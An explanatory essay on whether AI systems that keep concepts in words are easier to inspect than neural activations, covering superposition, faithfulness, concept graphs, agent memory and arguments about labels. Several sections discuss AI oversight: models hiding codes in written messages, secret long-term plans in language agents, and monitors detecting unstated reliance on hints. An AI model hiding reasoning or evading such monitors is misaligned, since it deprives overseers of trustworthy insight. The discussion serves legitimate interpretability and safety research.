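# Are concepts written in natural language easier to inspect than neural activations?

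## What it means to inspect a system's internal state

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. A system's internal state is the information it holds and works from at a given moment, such as stored facts, intermediate results or notes. Some AI systems keep part of this state in words. A concept graph, for example, stores knowledge as nodes for concepts and links for the relations between them, all named in ordinary language. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Apart from any such text, neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, keep their state as numbers. Inspecting a system's internal state means reading these words or numbers to find out why the system acted as it did. Researchers disagree about how much easier the words make this.

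### Activations and features

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights fixed during training, and passes on a new list. A language model does this at every position in a text, roughly once per word. The list a layer produces at one position is called an activation. Each number in the list corresponds roughly to one neuron, and a large model's lists contain thousands of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post about the AI company's Claude models, describes the whole process as words going in, long lists of numbers in the middle, and words coming out.

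Someone who finds 0.37 in the 212th place of such a list has learned almost nothing. In some parts of a network, such as the main channel between the layers of a transformer (the usual design for language models), the places are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply a random linear transformation to the numbers there, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model with the same behavior and entirely different numbers. Elsewhere the network applies an operation to each number separately, which gives each place a distinct role. Even there, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Brains have them too. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures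 of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that seems to stand for one concept. A direction is a fixed mix of increases and decreases across many positions in the list. A well-known example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. Elhage and colleagues write an activation as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁, W₂ and so on are the directions of the features and x₁, x₂ and so on are their strengths. Reading an activation then means working out from the sum which features are present and how strongly.

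Researchers have not settled what counts as a part, or feature, of a network's internal state. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting features to properties that people understand would exclude a chemical structure found through a protein-folding model but unknown to chemists. They loosely defined features as properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Without an agreed definition, two competent people can disagree about what an activation contains even if neither has made a mistake.

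Recovering features from their sum would be simple if each feature had its own neuron, but according to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way interfere with one another, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.

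Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colors. Suppose a network stores mixtures of red, green and blue in two numbers. It can place red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, is stored as (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, is also stored as (1/3, 0), because the first number is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 and green and blue cancel in the second. A reader who sees only (1/3, 0) can't tell which color it represents. A reader who also knows that no color mixes more than two of the three can rule out salmon, but this requires an assumption about the data in addition to the stored numbers.

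Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks they trained to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that researchers have since extracted millions of feature directions from language models. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

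### One fact in three forms

Take the fact that rain wets the pavement. An inspector might meet it in any of these forms:

| Form | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Labeled link in a concept graph | rain → wets → pavement |
| Activation | 0.37, −1.82, 0.05, 2.41, … |
| Sentence the model writes for itself | "It has rained, so the pavement will be wet." |

The numbers are invented. An activation also exists only while the network processes a particular input, such as a question about slippery streets, whereas a stored link persists. The network's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights. Still, anyone who knows English can understand the link and the sentence at a glance but can't interpret the numbers.

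Whether an inspector can learn anything about the system from those readable words depends on their role in it. Working text is text that the system reads and acts on. The sentence in the table is working text if the model then uses it in its answer. Descriptive text is text that a person or another model writes to describe what an internal state contains. If a researcher studies the list of numbers and writes "something about wet streets" beside it, that note is descriptive, as is the output of a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English. Deleting descriptive text does not change how the system runs.

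A label, the word or phrase attached to a node, can be descriptive text or working text. If a program finds node 4071, follows its links by number, and displays "rain" only for the engineer, the label is descriptive, because renaming the node "sunshine" doesn't change the program's predictions. If a language model instead reads the graph as text and reasons from the words, the label is working text, because the same change may lead the model to expect wet pavements on sunny days or to discard the link as an error. Critics of named concepts base their argument on the first kind of program, where scrambling every label would not affect behavior.

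*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information extracted from a model after the fact and may not show how it works. Transparency could mean that a person can step through the entire model in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties. Lipton's example of a meaningful part is a decision-tree node described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", which restates a test that anyone can look up in the model. For post-hoc explanation, Lipton cites a system in which one model chose actions and a second model, trained to imitate human players' explanations, turned the first one's state into verbal explanations. Because this training rewarded resemblance to what people had said, the explanations could sound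 plausible without describing the real decisions.

Descriptive text is an after-the-fact explanation. Working text may be transparent, but this has to be shown. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim that something is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, which weights some parts of the input more heavily than others. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation of the model's decisions until later work cast doubt on it.

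### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg define the two terms used in most of this debate. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produces the system's behavior, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. They argue that human ratings of explanations can measure only plausibility, since people who could judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input.

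*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position when asked for a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it. Psychologists call this confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on its everyday form, explains that a person who has no access to the true answer offers one anyway, with no intent to deceive.

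In response to the study, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that position was a cause of the decision process but not part of it, so failing to report it does not discredit introspection. Others object that the effect shows up only across the group, so nobody can say which shoppers it swayed. Even if both objections are right, a person can give a sincere and sensible reason that misses what influenced the choice, and a listener cannot tell from the reason that this has happened.

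The same gap appears with language models. According to work reviewed in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), people often find a model's account of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. A model can also get an answer wrong and give a faithful account of the bad reasoning behind it, which is more useful to an inspector. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

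One way to find out is intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state and checking whether behavior changes as the explanation predicts. In the shop, one could shuffle the stockings. If customers still choose whatever lies on the right, quality was not the reason for their choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes intervention as the usual way to verify claims about neural networks and gives an example from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered Austin, and a feature for Texas seemed to be active as it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If they had been wrong that the first feature represented Texas, there would have been no reason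 to expect that answer.

The features in this test belonged to a substitute network that researchers had trained to imitate Claude, so the only evidence the test gives about Claude itself is the change in Claude's answer. The test is also slow because each prompt takes a lot of human work.

### What "easier" can mean

Lipton asked that every claim about interpretability include a specific definition. "Easier to inspect" needs at least three separate measures, because a form of internal state can score well on one and badly on another.

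Speed is how quickly a person can read the state. Words are clearly faster to read than activations. Anthropic concedes that its earlier tools for studying activations produce complex objects that trained researchers must interpret with care. But the advantage of words shrinks as the text grows. Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Similarly, nobody will ever read all the links in a concept graph with millions of them, even though each takes only a second to read. Following the few links behind a single decision may still be quick.

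Accuracy is how often a reader's conclusions are right. Intervention measures accuracy directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to the model's internals. An observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly changed version. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. This test is stricter than asking whether explanations help people do their jobs. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it and would perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to how it reached its answers.

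Coverage is how much of the state the reading takes in. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million extracted features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so the dictionary had missed information that mattered a good deal. Coverage is also a concern with working text, because a reader can take in every word of "It has rained, so the pavement will be wet" and still see none of the activations from which the model wrote it.

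## The view that concepts kept in language are easier to inspect

Supporters of this view want AI systems to store their knowledge and plans in words. An inspector can then read them quickly, search for a sentence by topic, trace it to the decisions it influenced, and change it, using only a search box and a text editor.

### A small concept graph at work

Imagine an assistant that advises people on how to walk across a town. It keeps its knowledge of the town in a concept graph, and a language model reads the graph to answer questions. Five links are enough to show how this works:

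| Entry | Link | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain → wets → pavement | developers' starter set |
| 2 | Mill Lane → has surface → polished stone | council survey, 2019 |
| 3 | polished stone → when wet, becomes → slippery | safety leaflet |
| 4 | Mill Lane → leads in 6 minutes to → station | town map |
| 5 | High Street → leads in 9 minutes to → station | town map |

The assistant stored entry 2 after reading the council's survey. The language model picked out two concepts and a relation from the sentence "Mill Lane has a polished stone surface." The program already had a node named Mill Lane, so it only created a node for polished stone, then linked the two and recorded the source and date.

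Someone asks for the best way to the station on a rainy morning. The program searches for nodes named in the question or the weather report, and finds "station" and "rain". From "station" it follows entries 4 and 5 back to the two streets. From Mill Lane it follows entry 2 to polished stone, then entry 3 to slippery. It also retrieves entry 1 from "rain". In a graph with millions of links, the program would stop after a few such steps and return a few dozen entries.

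The program then pastes the entries into the language model's input, next to the question. The model outputs, "Take High Street. Mill Lane is shorter, but its stone gets slippery in the rain," and lists the entries it used. The links are part of the text the model processes to produce this answer.

A user points out that the council resurfaced Mill Lane last spring. An engineer finds that entry 2 dates from 2019 and changes "polished stone" to "rough asphalt". On the next wet morning, the assistant recommends Mill Lane. The engineer has corrected the system without retraining it, and the edit is also an intervention that tests whether entry 2 was behind the earlier advice. If the assistant had still recommended High Street, entry 2 would not have been the reason, or at least not the only one.

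### Searching, comparing, tracing and deleting

An inspector can search the graph for Mill Lane by typing the name, which brings up entries 2 and 4. Activations have no such index. To search them for Mill Lane, a researcher might collect activations from many texts that mention the lane and many that don't, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The researcher needs a new probe for each topic and has to think of the topic first, whereas someone browsing the graph can come across a topic they never thought to look for.

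Comparing two versions of the graph is just as simple. If the engineer saves it on Monday and again on Friday, any program that compares text files will show that entry 2 changed. Subtracting Monday's activation from Friday's for the same question gives thousands of differences with no obvious meaning. If the company retrained the network in between, the same position in the two lists may not represent the same thing, since two networks can behave identically with entirely different numbers.

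The engineer removes Mill Lane from the graph by deleting entries 2 and 4. A neural network has no such entry to delete, because its activations are temporary and the weights used to recall one street are also used for much else.

Tracing a decision to an entry takes more work, and developers have begun to build tools for it. *MemoSync* (2026) describes one for coding agents, which are language models that write and run software and keep notes between sessions. After each run, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the exchange and judges whether each stored note was violated, shaped the agent's work, did not apply to the task, or had no visible effect. In one example, a developer asks the agent to charge a test order. The audit marks a note as violated, and the developer clicks through to the evidence in the transcript, "amount: 12.5". The developer then makes the note mandatory for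 the next turn, and the next audit marks it as having shaped the agent's work. The audit can find violations that the agent did not mention, but its verdicts come from a model's reading of the transcript. Testing whether a note made a difference would require removing it and running the task again.

A text store also lets an auditor find out where information was lost. In *MemAudit* (2026), an agent encounters facts about a user during various tasks and writes some of them down. An auditor then tries to recover the facts, once from the whole store and once from only the notes that the agent's own search returns. If a fact is missing from the whole store, the agent failed to write it down in usable form. If it is in the store but not in the search results, the search failed. An engineer could use the same comparison to find out whether the walking assistant gave bad advice because an entry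 did not exist or because the program did not fetch it.

Tracing an entry back to its source is harder than the table above suggests, because an agent that condenses long conversations into short notes may cite only some of the passages behind a note. The auditing method in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) therefore checks each note twice, first against the agent's citations and then with up to 12 more passages from a keyword search. This separates notes that have no basis from notes with incomplete citations. A note that fails both checks may still have a basis, because the search may have missed the right passage.

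Reading the store also doesn't show how its contents developed. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that users who can open an AI companion's memory see its contents at one moment, but not what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. Developers could partly fix this by keeping old versions, but these would not include anything the system never wrote down.

### Graphs that hold vectors instead of words

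The word "slippery" in entry 3 covers surfaces from damp tiles to black ice. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) proposed a medium that keeps the graph but replaces the words with more precise embeddings (also called vectors), like the ones for "king" and "queen". Each node would carry an embedding, and links would connect the nodes much as grammar connects words. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called these structures quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. *QNR Prospects* (2022), a plain-language review, presents them as a way to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols. Supporters of the two approaches had long formed separate camps.

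In his full report, *QNRs*, Drexler calls natural language "a poor medium" for neural systems, partly because its vocabulary is "nondifferentiable". Training improves a network by changing its numbers a little at a time. It can adjust embeddings this way, but there are no small steps between the words "damp" and "wet". Embeddings can also represent things that are hard to put into words, such as the exact difference between two faces.

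QNRs therefore lie between words and activations, so Drexler makes moderate claims about their legibility. He expects training to produce nodes and groups of nodes that each stand for a distinct thing and combine in distinct ways. In the best case, their content would stay close to natural language, and people could translate it with some loss of detail. In a less favorable case, people could still outline what a structure was about, perhaps with a diagram. In the worst case he considers plausible, an inspector could recognize little more than the topic, such as stars rather than molecules, but could still search by topic and delete the results without being able to read them. Drexler also expects correction to resemble editing a set of statements. If many systems share one store, a single edit would apply to all of them.

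One commenter objected that the hard-to-understand part of the work still has to happen somewhere. Suppose a network performs impressively using representations that nobody understands, and performs just as well after its designers force it to keep its knowledge in simple graphs of understandable pieces. The commenter argued that the most likely explanation is that the processing that nobody understands has moved into the parts the designers left unconstrained. Stronger training would make the problem worse, because training reinforces useful processing wherever the constraints allow it. The commenter still thought QNRs could give a rough picture of what a system knows.

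Drexler replied that this assumes a single agent that does everything. He expects many specialized systems, each with only the resources its task requires, drawing on a large shared store. A system that drives a car, for example, doesn't need advanced quantum physics. But he accepted that opaque networks would still handle skilled action and conversation. Limiting each network's resources would limit what it could hide, though he gave no estimate in his reply of how much it could still hide.

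Another commenter pointed out that Drexler had not discussed drift. Words change meaning as knowledge grows, and neural representations also shift over time, including in mice. If the embedding at a node changes as a system learns, an earlier translation of it may no longer be accurate.

### Networks that pass written notes between their layers

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered prizes for work on what it called Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. ARC's example was a vault whose AI guard may know that a diamond is gone even though the camera still shows it in place. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one participant suggested rewarding the system during training for using concepts that people share. The reply was that the most accurate predictor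 might be incomprehensible, in which case developers who insisted on shared concepts would lose to competitors who did not, unless the loss in performance was small and everyone agreed to accept it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in the same discussion for a strategy that would work even at a very high cost, and outlined one in which certain layers of a network would pass on natural language instead of activations. People would check that the language was relevant, meaningful and concise, and would train AI systems to do the same checks on a larger scale. Training would also require that a changed input lead to a sensible change in output. Less capable AI systems could paraphrase each message before passing it on, which would make it hard for the network to hide a code in its choice of words.

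Kaplan thought the loss of performance might be enormous, though possibly much smaller for extremely capable systems. He considered it crucial how powerful the pieces between the messages would be. In the most cautious design, each piece would be no more capable than a person, while the riskiest would split the network in half with a single layer of language, leaving two powerful, unreadable parts.

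He also raised a worry that applies to every proposal of this kind: a system could be so large and complex that it behaves badly even though each step makes sense. The answer to a simple question, such as whether the system is deceiving its users, might not appear in any single message. He suggested training other models to work out from the messages what the system is doing overall.

A reply to Kaplan traced this worry to how developers train the system. They could train each piece to carry out a process they understand and trust, which the reply described as safe but limited in capability. Or they could adjust the messages until the whole system gets good results. Each message would still make sense, but nobody would know why the messages lead to good results, and any bad behavior would come directly from the training. The second approach may perform better, but when a system is trained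 mainly for results, the readability of its individual steps is weak evidence that it is safe.

A related experiment suggests that the loss in performance could be large. According to PulseAugur's *Partially rewriting an LLM in natural language*, researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to replace parts of an already trained language model with simulations based on written descriptions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary of features, and predicted when each feature would be active from a description of it. The descriptions failed for a significant portion of the active features, and the model's performance dropped drastically. Kaplan's network might do better because it would have learned to work through language from the start. But the result counts against the idea that today's descriptions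 could replace activations.

Some researchers want models to exchange activations instead of text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* argues that language may be a poor way for models to share information. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary but outputs only one, and the rest of that information can be lost. If agents work better when they exchange activations, developers will have a reason to give up readable messages.

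### Agents that keep their goals and plans in writing

The walking assistant stores facts in words. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes a broader argument about systems that also store their goals and plans in words. These systems, called language agents, consist of a language model, files of sentences, and a program that controls when the model reads from the files and writes to them.

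Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with such agents. The program records each character's observations as sentences. The language model rates their importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. The program stores all of this in the same file. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day winning over voters. Anyone who opened the file could see what he was trying to do.

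The argument for safety has four premises:

1. The stored sentences work as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans, because the program uses them to determine what the agent does.
2. People can read those sentences, and so can learn what the agent wants and intends.
3. The agent's stated reasons match its choices. If someone asks the model for the pros and cons of a plan, the answer should predict how the plan would change in other circumstances.
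4. The underlying model can't pursue a secret long-term plan of its own. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model itself remains largely uninterpretable. They compare it to a brain, since people explain one another's decisions by referring to beliefs and desires even though nobody can explain a decision neuron by neuron. They call the level of neurons subpersonal and the level of beliefs and desires personal, and argue that language agents make the personal level readable. A less capable AI system could also read each of the agent's plans, rate how dangerous it is and stop the agent if necessary.

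To illustrate the stakes, they start from an estimate of about 10 percent for the chance that artificial general intelligence leads to catastrophe because people lose control of it. With the reductions they think language agents justify, this falls to 1.9 percent on a modest reading and 0.05 percent on a stronger one. These figures are judgments, not measurements. Only part of the reduction comes from readable plans, and another part comes from being able to give an agent its goal in plain English.

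The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support it by saying that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. That may have been true in Smallville, but developers now train models to work as agents, and the instructions for a coding agent usually make its role clear. The premise also depends on people recognizing a harmful plan when they read it. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument on a forum for alignment researchers, a commenter recalled that Paul Christiano had worried about attacks on the underlying model in a similar scheme. His solutions had required a lot of resources, and the commenter saw no comparable discussion for language agents.

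### What has to be true for the text to be useful

All these proposals work only if the system acts on the text, uses words with the meanings people give them, and does little of importance outside the text.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents that learn from experience act on their stored text, using four agent designs, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks. The agents' memory contained raw records, which are step-by-step accounts of earlier successes, and condensed notes, such as general lessons drawn from those accounts. The researchers emptied, scrambled or replaced each kind of text and measured the agents' performance. These changes usually lowered performance sharply when made to the raw records, but usually made little difference when made to the condensed notes.

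One design, ReasoningBank, had only condensed notes to work from. Removing the notes lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks. But when the researchers replaced the words with meaningless characters such as "%$#&", success hardly fell and sometimes rose slightly. An inspector who read those notes to learn why the agent succeeded would have been misled. In some tasks the agent succeeded without the notes and failed with them, often because they drew it away from what the user wanted.

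This result is a problem for concept graphs, because their short general entries resemble condensed notes more than raw records. It is not conclusive, because Zhao and colleagues mainly compared success rates, and an agent can change many decisions and still succeed as often. They also found that vague notes were part of the problem. "Mill Lane has a polished stone surface" is much more specific than a general lesson about choosing safe routes, so an agent may be more likely to use it.

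Corrections can also fail to take effect. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes tests of personal assistants whose stored facts about a user had changed. Even with the right memory supplied, the assistants handled only 28.3 percent of cases correctly. An added step that checked their answers for outdated assumptions raised this to 67.3 percent. On a separate set of 100 scenarios, accuracy rose from 37.3 to 68 percent. The hardest assumptions to catch were those an answer relied on without stating. An auditor based on GPT-5.5 found only 38 percent of these when it started from the draft answer. The walking assistant would make this kind of error if it knew about the new asphalt on Mill Lane but still told people to allow nine minutes for the walk.

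The assumption about meaning has good initial support, because language models learn words from human writing. But meanings can shift with further training, as the objection about drift suggests, and a network trained to perform well could use ordinary words as a code. Critics of labels go further, arguing that an inspector may learn nothing about what a node does from its name. Experiments with concept bottleneck models, which must predict a set of named concepts before they answer, have tested whether names keep their meaning during training. An engineer could test this in the walking assistant by replacing "slippery" with "slick", which should leave the advice unchanged, and then with "safe", which should change it.

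Influences from outside the text are the hardest to check, because reading the text doesn't reveal them. Deleting Mill Lane from the graph does not delete what the language model learned about the lane from maps and travel guides in its training data. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this with 100 questions that require combining several facts. An agent with its stored experience intact answered 62 percent correctly. After each of seven alterations to its raw records or condensed notes, it scored between 63 and 65 percent, which suggests that it relied mostly on the model's existing knowledge. Written reasoning has the same problem, since it can omit something that influenced the answer.

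### A direct comparison

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of the two forms of internal state. The study compares versions of one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that were trained to reason in different ways. One version wrote out its steps before answering. Others used latent reasoning, which replaces the written steps with a few activations that the model feeds back into itself.

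The researchers then gave each version questions with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1020. If the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, the model had relied on it. Automated monitors had to detect this reliance from the run with the hint alone. The score in the table below is the chance that a monitor ranks a case of reliance above a case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test questions came from different collections than the training questions. The latent model is a type called CODI.

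| What the monitor used | Math | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Activations of the same model | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent model: answer only | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Latent model: hidden steps turned into text | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Latent model: activations | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Readable reasoning helped in math. When the model had relied on a hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent otherwise. Readable reasoning did not help with everyday questions, where the model could write plausible support for almost any answer. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the type of task and the degree of access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was readable.

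Activations gave the better score in each pair, but the probes that read them needed training on examples already labeled as showing reliance or not. The probes were also less dependable on unfamiliar material. For a second type of latent model, the probe scored only 0.53 on everyday questions. An ordinary language model with no special training scored 0.87 in math by reading the written reasoning. If "easier" means that an inspector can start without preparation, text has a clear advantage. The result is weaker evidence for natural language in particular, because the written math consisted of bare equations such as 3*400=1200.

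The experiment tested one small model with one kind of hint, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the model's reliance on hints. All the monitors were programs. No published study seems to have asked people to find the same fault in two matched systems, one that keeps its concepts in words and one in activations.

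## The view that labels do not show what a node means

The walking assistant's graph is easy to read because its nodes have names such as "rain" and "slippery". Some researchers object that a name shows only what somebody chose to call a node. They argue that an inspector has to study what a node does to learn what it stands for, and that this is no easier in a graph than in a neural network. The objection was first made about programs of the 1970s.

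### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after mental abilities, such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and then credited the programs with those abilities. He called these names wishful mnemonics. In a short summary of the paper, Ireson-Paine explains that the names describe what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. McDermott admitted that he made such mistakes himself.

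*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Drew McDermott's argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott says the researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince himself or anyone else that it carries out some part of understanding. Any evidence would then have to come from what the loop does.

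The same test works on concept graphs, which researchers at the time called semantic networks. A network might contain the link IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but the link now reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The original link seemed to contain knowledge about minds because its readers already had that knowledge.

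In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) took the test further by replacing all the English names with codes. Nobody who sees G1071(G1072, G1073) can tell whether the programmer had happiness, apples or hamburgers in mind. He wrote that the English names "don't grow back" once someone deletes them.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that real graphs use each name in more than one place. If a graph also records that light and waves both produce interference patterns, a reader could restore a deleted link between light and waves. Many links together might therefore define happiness, even though one link can't. If every word in the walking assistant's graph were scrambled, an inspector could still see that two nodes have the same relation to a third, with a 6 attached to one link and a 9 to the other. The two nodes could be streets that lead to a station, or ovens that bake the same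 loaf. Thousands more links would rule out most of the wrong guesses, but the inspector would have to decipher the graph like a code, which the words were supposed to make unnecessary.

Mitchell found that wishful names were still common 45 years after McDermott's paper, including for tests. When programs outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. She objected that these tests covered only narrow versions of the abilities they were named after, and that programs could do well on many of them through statistical shortcuts. Mitchell thinks such names mislead the public and shape how experts think about their own systems, even if researchers mean them only as shorthand.

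Some designers use mental terms on purpose. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) reviews programs that keep records of their own processing. It cites an argument that these records should use everyday psychological words, because words like "memory" and "attention" are specific enough to be useful and general enough to fit many systems. One of the programs, CRAM, connects its mental terms to software components as they run, so an inspector can check the components as well as the words.

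### Wentworth's argument

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth turned McDermott's complaint into an argument about interpretability. He starts with a small causal model like those in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone runs the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, which makes it slippery.

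In such a model, each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes with arrows leading into it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete situation:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Suppose that on a spring day the chance of rain is 50 percent, the chance that the sprinkler ran is 10 percent, and the sidewalk is wet if either happened. The chance of a wet sidewalk is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. Someone who sees a wet sidewalk should put the chance of rain at 0.5/0.55, or about 91 percent. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 50 percent, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. A sensible person would reason this way, so the model looks easy to interpret.

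Wentworth then replaces the names with random strings. He also points out that the same mathematics could describe something else entirely, such as how well he sleeps:

| Original name | Random string | Name in the sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| season | G4471 | season |
| sprinkler | G0926 | room temperature |
| rain | G7310 | exercise |
| wet sidewalk | G2058 | sleep quality |
| slippery sidewalk | G6683 | productivity the next day |

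With any of these sets of names, the program computes 91 percent and then 50 percent. The argument that Wentworth builds on this has four steps:

1. To interpret a system is to find out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
2. The labels in a symbolic model play no part in its calculations, so the model behaves the same way whatever they are.
3. A label therefore can't establish what a node corresponds to. An inspector has to set it aside and work out the meaning from the rest of the system.
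4. Someone who studies a neural network has the same task. They might look for a neuron that reliably responds to trees, for example.

Wentworth concludes that neural networks are no less interpretable than symbolic models, because people can't check whether a node labeled "tree" represents trees any better than they can check what a neuron represents. The label may even do harm, because people who read "sprinkler" on a node tend to think they know what the node means. He suggests that one could call it lucky that neural networks are ahead of symbolic AI, since a node without a label at least makes it clear how little people know about it.

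The random strings prove that the labels do not affect how this kind of program runs, but that is not enough to establish the conclusion. One commenter distinguished between knowing how a system's parts interact to produce an output and knowing what the parts stand for. The sprinkler network still shows the interactions when its names are scrambled. An inspector can see that G2058 depends directly only on G0926 and G7310, and can calculate what will happen if G7310 changes. Wentworth accepted that a causal model is useful in this way, but he thinks interpretability is about the model's connection to the world.

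Two tasks of the same kind can also differ greatly in difficulty. The sprinkler network is already divided into five nodes, so the inspector only has to find out what each one stands for. In a neural network that stores many features in overlapping directions, the inspector first has to find those features. Another commenter similarly said that a network's features are hard to locate, let alone name.

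Part of the disagreement was about the word "interpretable". A commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. The commenter called it interpretable, even though it works badly, because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because the natural reading of it as a tree detector is wrong. Both descriptions fit, since the code is clear but its label is false. Reading the code lets an inspector avoid the mistake of relying on the label alone.

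### Nodes that people design and nodes that training produces

Labels can be better grounded than the scrambled network suggests. The commenter with the tree detector pointed out that a conventional program might take the season from a calendar and set "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Renaming the node would not disconnect the sensor. An engineer could still follow the wire to the valve, open it and watch the node change. Wentworth replied that variables in ordinary programs also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. He agreed that the problem is much worse in a learned system than in a hand-built one of the same size. But he thought it was unfair to compare a hand-built graph with a learned network, because nobody could hand-build a graph that does everything neural networks do.

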